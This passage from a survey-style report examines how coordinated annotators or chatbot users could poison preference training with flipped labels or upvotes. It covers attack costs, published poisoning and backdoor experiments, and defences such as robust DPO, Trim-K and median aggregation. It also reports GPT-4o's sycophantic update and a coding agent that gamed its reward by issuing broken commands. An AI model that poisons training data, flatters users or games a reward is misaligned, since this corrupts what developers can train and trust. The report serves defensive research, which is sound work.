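Paid annotators usually judge prompts and answers that other people supplied, so a coalition among them controls only its own labels. Researchers call an attack that uses false labels "label flipping", because each one swaps the winner and loser of a comparison. It is a form of poisoning, which means inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns. In several published experiments, flipping a few percent of the labels changed a model's behaviour. But most of these experiments let the attacker choose the most useful labels to flip from the whole dataset, which annotators can't do.

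### Why agreed flips do more than random errors

Replacing an honest label with a false one changes a training step by the same amount however confident the model is. In the earlier example of reward-model training, A had a 73% chance of beating B, so an honest label for A pushed the scores with a force of 0.27 and a false label pushed them the other way with a force of 0.73. The replacement therefore shifts the total by 1. If the model gave A a 95% chance, the two forces would be 0.05 and 0.95, which also add up to 1.

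Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved the equivalent result for a simplified form of DPO. In their version, a fixed list of numbers, called features, describes each answer, and training adjusts only the weight on each feature. Flipping one label changes the gradient, which sets the direction and size of a training step, by

$$\beta\,\big(\psi(y_w)-\psi(y_l)\big)$$

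Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the answers the honest rater chose and rejected, $\psi$ gives an answer's features, and $\beta$ is the usual DPO parameter. The formula doesn't depend on the model's current weights, so the effects of several flips add up. Flips that point in the same direction reinforce one another, while unrelated flips partly cancel.

Suppose that 10,000 comparisons each include one answer that praises a certain brand, and that honest raters don't care about the brand, so their votes split 5,000 to 5,000. If 400 raters click the wrong answer by accident, the margin typically shifts by about 40 votes, in either direction. If 400 raters who would have voted against the brand agree to vote for it instead, the margin shifts by 800 votes in its favour. The coordinated flips shift the margin 20 times as far as the accidental ones, and 20 is the square root of the number of flipped votes.

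Random errors can't reverse a clear preference unless they affect more than half of the labels. If honest raters prefer A by 6,000 to 4,000, then 400 random errors leave A ahead by about 5,920 to 4,080. If coordinated raters instead flip 400 labels from A to B, A's lead shrinks to 5,600 to 4,400, and 1,000 such flips produce a tie.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), by the same three researchers, compares random and coordinated label flips on real data. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and trained a simplified DPO model on the result. They used KL divergence to measure how far its answer probabilities had moved from those of a model trained on the original labels. Random flips moved the model by 0.041. Flips chosen together to push it towards the opposite of what it would have learned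 moved it by 0.289, seven times as far. The researchers describe 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

### Early attacks

One of the first attacks on chatbot training was RankPoison, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) described in *RLHFPoison*. It flips labels so that the longer answer is marked as preferred, choosing comparisons where the flip should do little harm to the model's other behaviour. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, repeated the attack with 5% of the labels flipped. Answers became 25% to 163% longer, depending on the model and dataset.

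In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) took about 30,000 comparisons of how harmful two answers were and tried to promote the answer that an honestly trained reward model had scored lowest. They flipped the labels of the comparisons in which the losing answer most resembled this target. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, made the poisoned reward model prefer the target to other answers essentially every time.

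So few flips were enough because the dataset reuses a fairly small set of prompts and answers. Many comparisons contained an answer nearly identical to the target, and flipping those gave the reward model consistent evidence in the target's favour. The result came from a single run because training a language model was expensive. In other settings the attack had to flip a far larger share of the labels. It needed 5% to reach full success on product recommendations, and in two of three simulated robot tasks it succeeded only slightly more than half the time even with 10%.

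The effect carried over from the reward model to the language model trained on it. The language model had originally produced one randomly chosen target less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of the labels raised that rate to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%. The reward model's overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen little sign of an attack.

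Other early studies gave the attacker more control. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added complete comparisons of their own, equal to 1–5% of the original dataset, and got models to mention a chosen entity favourably or unfavourably. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared many models under attacks that altered answers as well as labels, and found that larger models were not reliably more resistant. Some researchers have also planted hidden triggers, phrases that make a model misbehave only when they appear in a prompt. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues found that such attacks needed to poison as little as 0.5% of the data with DPO, compared with at least 4% for training with a separate reward model.

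These experiments showed that attacks work, but not how few false labels an attacker needs. A poor choice of false labels in an experiment would make a dataset look safer than it is. Two 2026 papers address the question of the minimum number mathematically.

### The cheapest way to train a chosen reward model

Kusaka and colleagues start with an attacker who already has a list of false labels, perhaps from RankPoison, that would produce the desired reward model. They ask whether fewer false labels could produce exactly the same model.

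Often they could, because training uses only certain totals from the labels. Let $\theta_i$ be the share of labels in comparison $i$ that favour its first answer, and let $\phi_i$ be the difference between the two answers' features. If the features are fixed, the best-fitting feature weights $r$ satisfy

$$\sum_i \sigma(r\cdot\phi_i)\,\phi_i=\sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i$$

This resembles the condition behind the Borda count, but with a total for each feature instead of a win total for each answer. The labels affect the reward model only through these totals, so two sets of labels with the same totals train the same model, even if they disagree about many individual comparisons.

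For example, suppose a reward model's only feature is an answer's length and raters chose the longer answer in every comparison. Flipping one label on a pair whose answers differ by 300 words has the same effect as flipping three labels on pairs whose answers differ by 100 words.

With thousands of features, finding the best substitution becomes an optimisation problem. Let $\theta_O$ be the honest labels, $\theta_A$ the original attack, $\zeta$ the change the attacker makes to each label, and $\Phi$ the matrix whose columns are the feature differences. The attacker then solves

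$$\min_{\zeta}\ \|\zeta\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O),\qquad 0\le\theta_O+\zeta\le 1$$

The aim is to minimise the total change in the labels. The equation keeps every feature total the same as in the original attack, and the inequalities keep each share between zero and one. Standard software can solve such problems even for large datasets.

Kusaka and colleagues also bounded the answer. Write $\Delta=\theta_A-\theta_O$ for the original attack's changes and $P\Delta$ for the part of them that affects the feature totals. The cheapest attack costs at least

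$$\frac{\|P\Delta\|_2^2}{\|P\Delta\|_\infty}$$

which is the sum of the squared entries of $P\Delta$ divided by its largest entry in absolute value. The cost also can't exceed that of the original attack. The paper gives a lower upper limit when the original attack leaves some disagreement in every comparison, but this generally guarantees no saving if each comparison has only one label. In simulations, the cheapest attack cost somewhere between the lower bound and the total size of $P\Delta$, which was three to four times as large.

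An attacker can potentially reduce the number of false labels needed the most when a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, because many different sets of labels then give the same totals. In the simulations, reductions began to appear once there were about five comparisons per feature. With more features, the attacker needs at least as many false labels to produce a given reward model, because there are more totals to match.

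The researchers then applied the method to RankPoison with three language models that have 3,072 to 5,120 features. It removed 20–30% of the flips on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, 8–13% on one of 73,907, and none on one of 3,820. Removing flips also weakened the attack. On the largest dataset, one model's answers became 27% longer instead of 55%. The theory predicts no such loss, but it assumes that the attacker can change a label by a fraction and that the model's features stay fixed. In practice, labels have to be rounded, and training the whole language model changes the features.

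The results show that a known attack can flip more labels than a well-informed attacker would need to. But even the largest reduction left about 5,600 false labels out of 160,800, so the results don't suggest that a handful of annotators could have done the same.

### How many flips a target model requires

Yang and colleagues begin with the model that the attacker wants and work backwards to the labels. Training stops when the gradient is zero. At the attacker's target, the honest data produce a gradient $g^\dagger$ that isn't zero, so training would move the model away again. The attacker has to cancel that gradient with flips:

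$$\min_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big\|\sum_i x_i v_i+g^\dagger\Big\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the attacker flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise, $v_i$ is the fixed change that flip makes to the gradient, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the attacker will accept. A small remaining gradient guarantees that the trained model is close to the target.

The paper scales the features so that no single flip can change the gradient by more than $2\beta$. This gives a minimum number of flips:

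$$\text{flips}\ \ge\ \frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the gradient at the target has length 100, even an attacker who chooses labels perfectly needs about 500 false labels. The gradient is a sum over all comparisons, so duplicating an honest dataset roughly doubles this minimum and leaves the required share of the dataset about the same. However, experiments in which users also write the prompts suggest that the number of false labels can matter more than their share (see "Campaigns through thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback").

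The minimum assumes that every flip points exactly where the attacker wants. A stricter limit takes account of their directions. If each flip changes the gradient by at most $B$, then $K$ flips together can change it by at most

$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}$$

where $\mu$ measures how closely the two most similar flips line up, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for parallel ones. With 100 flips, the limit is $10B$ if $\mu$ is 0, $33B$ if it is 0.1 and $100B$ if it is 1. If the limit falls short of the length of $g^\dagger$ by more than $\varepsilon$, no choice of 100 labels can reach the target. A developer could use this to rule out specific attacks, but would have to name the target model first. Failing the test also doesn't mean that an attack exists.

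Deciding whether any set of flips reaches a target is NP-hard, so Yang and colleagues proposed two approximate methods. One searches carefully for the smallest set, while the other, which is much faster, repeatedly picks the flip most closely aligned with the remaining gap. On 50 comparisons from the Reddit dataset, both found all seven flips of an attack that the researchers had constructed in advance. The resulting model's answer probabilities differed from the target's by 0.012 in total and from the honest model's by 0.224. Because the researchers knew a solution existed and it flipped 14% of the labels, the experiment tests the search methods but provides little evidence about how easily someone could attack a full dataset.

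The theory is exact only for models with fixed features. When training changes the whole network, the effect of flipping a label depends on the network's current state, so an attacker can't calculate it once in advance.

### What ordinary raters could do

The studies differ in what the attacker controls. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) assumes that the attacker runs the software that trains the model, finds the comparisons about one topic and reverses some or all of their labels. The table compares this attack with the others.

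| Study | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows | Could ordinary raters do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (RankPoison) | Any labels, up to a limit | All comparisons, and scores from an honest reward model | Roughly, by choosing the longer answer |
| Wu and colleagues | Any labels, up to a limit | All or part of the dataset, and in some versions an honest reward model | Partly, by favouring answers like the target |
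| *Best-of-Venom* | Complete added comparisons | What the promoted answers should contain | No, if the developer supplies the answers |
| *PoisonBench* | Answers and labels in part of the dataset | The comparisons being altered | No |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels, and prompts for hidden triggers | The dataset, and in some versions a model trained on it | Only the labels |
| *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* | All labels on a topic | Which comparisons concern the topic | Yes, for the comparisons they receive |
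| Kusaka and colleagues | Any labels | All comparisons and honest labels, the features and a target reward model | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Any labels | All comparisons and honest labels, the features, the training settings and a target model | No |

Raters usually can't see other people's labels and don't know the model's features, but they can agree on a rule beforehand, such as always rejecting an answer that criticises a certain company. Their false labels then point in roughly the same direction. Wu and colleagues tested simple methods that picked comparisons by their similarity to the target, and these often matched or beat the more mathematical ones. Raters could roughly copy this approach without knowing anything about the model.

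Choosing which labels to falsify is much harder. Wu and colleagues note that 70 annotators labelled the collection their data came from, so four of them could control nearly 6% of the labels, about 20 times the share falsified in the 0.3% attack. But if the developer assigns comparisons at random, those four would receive only about five of the 90 that the attack flips. The four could falsify many other labels on similar answers, with less effect per label. Wu and colleagues found that success fell fairly slowly as the attacker knew less of the data, but they tested this on simulated robots and video games, not on language models.

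The researchers recommend hiring many annotators, giving each a small share of the work, and having several people label each comparison. If three of the 70 annotators, chosen at random, judged every comparison, the four attackers would hold a majority on about 0.7% of them. One attacker could still decide the vote whenever the two honest annotators disagreed, so using several annotators protects clear-cut comparisons better than controversial ones.

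### Correcting for random errors

Developers can also use training methods designed to tolerate some false labels. Wu and colleagues tested three defences taken from other areas of machine learning. One removed unusual comparisons, another removed the comparisons that the model fitted worst, and the third added random noise to the labels. None had a significant effect in the language-model experiment. Researchers have since developed several defences for preference data.

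In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that each label is independently false with the same known probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$. They look for a loss whose average over the possible errors equals the ordinary DPO loss on the true label.

Let $\ell$ be the ordinary loss for a label, $\ell'$ the ordinary loss for the opposite label, and $f$ and $f'$ the corrected losses for the same two labels. If the true label has loss $\ell$, the developer sees it with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and sees the opposite with probability $\varepsilon$. The corrected losses must therefore satisfy

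$$(1-\varepsilon)f+\varepsilon f'=\ell,\qquad (1-\varepsilon)f'+\varepsilon f=\ell'$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$, the second by $\varepsilon$, and subtracting eliminates $f'$:

$$f=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When raters compare only two answers, minimising this loss estimates answer A's true share as $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $q$ is its observed share. Suppose honest raters prefer A by 60% to 40% and 30% of all labels flip at random. A's observed share falls to 54%, and the formula gives (0.54 − 0.30)/0.40, which recovers the original 60%.

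Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, for models with fixed features and sufficiently varied data, the error in the trained weights is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons. Random errors at a rate of 30% therefore make the bound 2.5 times as large, and collecting more data still drives it towards zero.

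A coalition breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose the 30% of labels that change are all honest votes for A. With 10,000 comparisons, A's votes fall from 6,000 to 3,000 and its observed share to 30%. The correction enlarges any majority in the labels, including a false one. Here it gives (0.30 − 0.30)/0.40, or zero, so training pushes the model towards never choosing A. Without the correction, the model would have learned that 30% of raters prefer A.

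In the 160,000-comparison experiment, the corrected loss also reduced the distance from honest training when flips were random, from 0.041 to 0.010, the best result of any method, but increased it from 0.289 to 1.079 when flips were targeted. The experiment gave the method the exact share of false labels. In practice, a developer would have to estimate that share, for instance by trying several values on held-out data, which may also contain the coalition's labels.

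### Treating false labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do not assume that errors are random. They give each comparison its own adjustment $\delta_i$, so that the chance of the recorded result becomes $\sigma(r_w-r_l+\delta_i)$. They penalise the total size of the adjustments, so most stay at zero. When a label strongly contradicts the reward model, a positive adjustment accounts for the mismatch, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit.

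The formula for the best adjustment implies that no single label can push the scores with a force greater than $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the false label from the earlier example pushes with a force of 0.5 instead of 0.73. But the forces from a coalition's labels still add up, because the limit applies to each label separately.

Bukharin and colleagues proved that the average squared error in the learned rewards is at most proportional to $(s+m)/n$, where $s$ is the number of false labels, $m$ the number of possible prompt-answer combinations and $n$ the number of comparisons. The effect of false labels disappears if their share approaches zero as the dataset grows, but if a coalition keeps that share constant, the guarantee eventually stops improving however much data the developer collects. The researchers tested the method on language models with randomly flipped labels, so the experiments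 don't show how it would perform against a coalition.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a still stronger attacker, who can inspect the dataset and then alter any share $\varepsilon$ of it, including the answers. Its method fits a reward model, drops the share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons that fit it worst, and repeats this with the rest. It then trains the final model cautiously, allowing for remaining errors in the reward.

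The resulting guarantee covers coordinated attackers, but some error can remain even with unlimited data. If the honest data cover every kind of answer well, the upper bound on this error is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker conditions, it is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which are 0.10 and 0.32 when 1% of the data are false. The bounds also grow with the number of features, $d$. One contains $d^{3/2}$, which is about 262,000 for a reward model with 4,096 features, so it is too loose to be useful for a chatbot of that size.

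Both methods judge a label by how badly it fits the others, which can fail on a narrow subject. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 comparisons includes 160 about one company, and a coalition coordinates false labels on 100 of them. The reward model will tend to follow the coalition's labels, and the 60 labels from honest raters will look like the outliers. The false labels make up only 0.1% of the dataset, so the average error across all subjects can still be small.

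### Newer methods

Yang and colleagues' defence, Trim-K, removes the $K$ comparisons whose gradients would change most if their labels were flipped, without guessing which labels are false. It calculates this change from the difference between the two answers, which is the same whichever one the rater chose. If up to $K$ labels were flipped, the false labels that remain can change the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$, where $N$ is the original number of comparisons and $\delta$ is the largest change that flipping any one remaining label would make to its comparison's gradient. Removing honest labels adds another error, which the paper bounds separately.

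The researchers tested several methods on the 160,000 Reddit comparisons, with 30% of the labels false in each attack. The figures show the distance from a model trained normally on honest labels, so lower is better.

| Training method | No false labels | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
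| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a penalty for leaving the starting model | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped the labels with the largest effect, because it removed all of them. It made matters slightly worse in the targeted attack, where it removed only 42% of the false labels along with many honest ones. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model helped much more. But the penalty works by making the model learn less from every label, including honest ones, so it does some harm even when nobody attacks.

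That drawback matters because most campaigns would control far less than 30% of the labels. In a smaller test on three datasets, a targeted attack on 5% of the labels moved ordinary DPO by 0.010 to 0.015, while DPO or Trim-K with the penalty ended up 0.023 to 0.039 away, so the defence did more damage than the attack. The penalised methods did better than ordinary DPO on all three datasets only once the attacker controlled 20% of the labels.

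Other researchers try to estimate the reliability of each label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each comparison its own probability of being false. Training ignores a label if the probability is 50% and can reverse it if the probability is higher. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also gives less weight to doubtful labels. Its relative error in the learned weights was 0.25 lower than ordinary DPO's when labels were flipped at random, but only 0.14 lower when the chance of a flip depended on the answers' features. The second case is closer to a campaign, in which raters misreport only on some kinds of answer.

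A coalition's labels can match those of people who sincerely share its view, so a training method that uses only the labels can't always identify which side is honest. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* used a separate set of clean labels to choose the settings for every method it compared. A developer could collect such a set from trusted raters, but it would help against a narrow campaign only if it included the subject the coalition targeted.

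## Campaigns through thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback

Chatbot users choose the prompt as well as the rating, so they can raise a subject whenever they like. But they don't write the answers, so they can reward a false statement only after the chatbot produces it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, describes how outsiders could gradually shift a model by drawing out biased answers and upvoting them, without breaking into the developer's systems.

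### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An accident at OpenAI provides the clearest evidence that such ratings can change a major product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

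The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the shift toward flattery. It concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

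None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it used the same kind of feedback in training the model and in deciding to release it. A trial like this offers little protection against misleading ratings, because a model trained to win upvotes will tend to do well in it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial.

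Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a campaign. The episode shows that users' ratings can help change a deployed model's personality, but it doesn't show how many organised ratings that would take or whether ratings can teach a model a particular false claim. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

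Users sometimes care enough about a chatbot's personality to organise a campaign for it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it in February 2026. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag of a movement to keep the model. Public posts can't show whether any of these users also coordinated their ratings.

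### What developers have disclosed since

Meta has published two accounts of training on users' reactions. In one, which covers Love reactions to Meta's assistant, Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes penalised the assistant for rightly refusing a request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to be useful only for tone and style. A campaign could probably influence such a system's personality more easily than its factual answers.

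Nie and colleagues found that their model of thumbs-up ratings had learned several unhelpful patterns. Users often skipped rating a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so the model favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. After an experiment with one version failed, the team stopped using predicted reactions as a direct target for reinforcement learning. It kept them as an extra score for ranking the chatbot's answers to the same prompt.

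Cursor trains its coding agent on users' responses. Jackson and colleagues report that this signal is noisy and that training needs large batches of data to make progress. They also describe how the agent exploited flaws in the reward. For example, the system originally discarded examples with broken commands, so the agent learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. They don't discuss users who might try to exploit the reward.

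OpenAI excludes business customers' data from training by default, so the ratings it uses presumably come mostly from personal accounts, which are easier for an outsider to open. Sincere users can also reward bad answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user responded positively after getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. A developer therefore can't treat every positive reaction to a harmful answer as a sign of a campaign.

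### Teaching a model false claims with ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT and IBM tested whether someone could teach a model a specific falsehood using only prompts and ratings. In their attack, a user prompts the model so that it sometimes gives the desired answer, then upvotes that answer when it appears. Training makes the answer more likely, and the change may carry over to ordinary questions on the same subject.

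The researchers simulated the feedback instead of submitting it to a live product. Their main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and they checked the results on another model of the same size. In the standard test, they trained the model on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for other users' feedback. They mostly trained with KTO, which learns from single upvotes and downvotes.

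The attacks were meant to make the model treat invented animals and false financial news as real, and write code that switches off a security check. In some tests the model chose between two answers, and in others it wrote its own answer.

| Test | Training method | Poisoned examples | All examples | Answers the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, multiple choice | KTO | 200 | 2,000 | 51% or 65% |
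| False news, multiple choice | KTO | 200 | 2,000 | 80.7% |
| False news, multiple choice | KTO | 100 | 10,100 | 73% |
| Insecure code, multiple choice | KTO | 200 | 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code, free answers | KTO | 200 | 2,000 | 60% |
| False claims, free answers | KTO | 5,000 | 10,000 | 16% |
| Invented animals, multiple choice | DPO | 200 | 2,000 | 11% |
| Invented animals, free answers | DPO | 200 | 2,000 | 5% |

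Before training, the model chose the false statement about an invented animal 5% of the time. The rate rose to 51% with one kind of poisoned prompt and 65% with another. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the first kind of prompt stopped the model from rejecting the false statement, but only the second produced a clear preference for it.

Even before the attack, the model chose the false version of the financial news 34% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones, that rose to 73%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who relied on such a test would have missed the attack.

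### Weaker results in free answers and with DPO

The attack mostly failed to spread false claims when the model answered open questions, which are the kind people usually ask chatbots. The researchers tried datasets of up to 5,000 examples with as many as 40% poisoned, and the model still answered questions about the animals and the news as it had before. In a preliminary test, the false claims appeared in 16% of free-form answers, but 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, and few campaigns could supply half of a developer's feedback.

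Hillel and colleagues also ran a version in which the attacker could write training examples directly, pairing ordinary questions with false answers. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were of this kind, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of free answers. KTO can therefore teach a model false facts. This is harder for a user to do because the upvoted answers come from contrived prompts, and what the model learns from those carries over poorly to ordinary questions.

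Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of free answers after only 200 poisoned examples. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that conflicts with what it has already learned. If so, habits and tone would be easier targets than facts. The GPT-4o episode fits that explanation, since the model could already flatter people before the update.

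The effects under DPO were 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in free answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. They report the 11% "relative to" the model before training, so it may be an increase rather than the final rate. DPO also needs pairs of answers, which a lone thumbs-up doesn't provide. The result shows that the attack can have some effect under another training method, but not that it works equally well.

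### Why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share

In the multiple-choice test on false news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data made little difference. The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most clean examples concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

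A rough formula shows when this should happen. If a developer goes through the data once, the total shift towards a false claim is about

$$\frac{\eta}{B}\left(N_p\,g+\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}h_i\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the number of examples in each training step, and $N_p$ and $N_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. Each poisoned example pushes the model towards the claim with force $g$, and clean example $i$ pushes it in the same direction with force $h_i$, which is negative if it pushes the other way. The formula ignores the way these forces change as the model learns.

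If the clean examples concern other subjects, each $h_i$ is close to zero and the shift depends only on $N_p$. Adding clean data adds training steps but doesn't shrink the effect of any poisoned example. Hillel and colleagues used 33 examples per step, so 2,000 examples take about 61 steps and 10,100 take about 306. In both cases, a poisoned example makes up one thirty-third of its step.

Honest ratings on the same subject have negative values of $h_i$, so they counteract the poison. If every new batch of clean data contains its usual proportion of these ratings, the attacker's share of the data matters again. For the same reason, the minimum number of flips that Yang and colleagues calculated for a fixed dataset grows with the amount of honest data. An obscure subject may have very few honest ratings to counteract a campaign, however large the dataset is.

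Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern when they poisoned the text that models learn from before any human rating. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

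Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using poisoned examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. But the extra examples were harmless instructions, and the number of examples showing the model refusing a harmful request always matched the number of poisoned ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unrelated data don't dilute an attack, but it doesn't test whether more honest data on the same subject would.

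Unlike chatbot users, these attackers also wrote the poisoned text themselves and used a trigger phrase that ordinary documents were unlikely to contain, so clean data had little chance to counteract the poisoning. The 250 figure therefore isn't an estimate of how many thumbs-ups a campaign needs. In the free-answer tests by Hillel and colleagues, even 2,000 poisoned ratings had no visible effect on the false claims.

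### What is unknown about commercial systems

Hillel and colleagues tried their prompts on GPT-5, which gave the answer the attacker wanted in 43% of attempts. This shows that a user can get a large commercial model to produce text the attacker would want to upvote, but the researchers had no way to train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings. They contacted major providers about the attack and acknowledged that commercial systems may have safeguards the researchers couldn't evaluate.

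One unknown is how much of the feedback a developer uses. Suppose a campaign submits 1,000 ratings and the developer trains on 10,000 ratings drawn at random from a pool of one million. The sample would include about ten of the campaign's ratings, or about one if the pool grew to ten million. A larger user base therefore dilutes an attack when the sample size is fixed. But developers may not sample at random. A developer who selected extra ratings on rare subjects, or only conversations with strong reactions, could increase the campaign's share of the training data.

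Filtering could also remove much of the poisoned feedback. The prompts in the experiment followed a few templates and looked unlike ordinary questions, so removing near-duplicates might have caught many of them, but the researchers didn't test this. A limit on ratings per account would stop one account from supplying 200, but 200 people could still submit one each (see "Detecting coordinated raters").

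The training method also affects which behaviors a campaign can reinforce. With a reward model, the chatbot learns from new answers it writes during training, not from the answer the user upvoted. Han and colleagues generated four answers per prompt. If a chatbot makes a certain false claim once in 1,000 answers, the claim will appear among the four for only about 0.4% of prompts on that subject, and training can't reinforce the claim when it doesn't appear. A friendlier tone or a careless coding habit appears far more often, so training has many more chances to reinforce it.

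It is also unclear how long the effects would last. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each update continued training the previous version on new ratings, a long campaign could build up its influence. If each update instead went back to an earlier model, the campaign's ratings would have to be in the data every time. Further training on clean data may also undo some of the damage. Souly and colleagues found that such training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but the rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, and they couldn't identify a consistent pattern.

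## Aggregation rules and payments that reduce the gain from misreporting

A developer who records which rater gave each label can choose how to combine the labels instead of pooling them anonymously. The impossibility theorems rule out a perfect choice, but some rules give a coalition much less influence than others. The developer can compare rules by how far a coalition with a given share of the raters can move the result.

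### The median

Suppose five raters say how formal a chatbot should be, and their answers are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The mean and the median are both 0.3. If the last rater reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 2.2, but the median stays at 0.3 because that rater's answer was already above it.

A coalition can move the median, but honest raters' values limit how far. If the coalition is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all raters and every member reports an enormous number, the median moves to the $0.5/(1-\varepsilon)$ quantile of the honest values. A 10% coalition can therefore push the median only to about the 56th percentile of honest values.

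| Coalition's share of raters | Percentile of honest values it can reach | Shift if honest values follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56th | 0.14 standard deviations |
| 20% | 63rd | 0.32 |
| 30% | 71st | 0.57 |
| 40% | 83rd | 0.97 |
| More than 50% | Any value at all | No limit |

A small change in percentile can still be a large change in value if honest raters fall into two camps. Suppose 52% of them want a formality of 0 and 48% want 1. A 10% coalition can then move the median from 0 to 1. On a scale limited to that range, the mean would move only from 0.48 to 0.53.

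The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) notes that on a single scale the median is also group-strategyproof. To raise the median, a coalition needs at least one member whose ideal is at or below it to report a value above it, and the higher median leaves that member worse off.

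This protects against people who join a campaign only because they want its result. An organiser can get around it by paying members to accept a result they dislike, or by using Sybil accounts, which have no preferences of their own. The percentile limits in the table still apply in both cases.

### Why the median can fail with several features

Raters usually care about more than one feature of an answer. Taking the median weight for each feature separately is a natural extension, but raters can manipulate this rule if the available answers force a trade-off between features.

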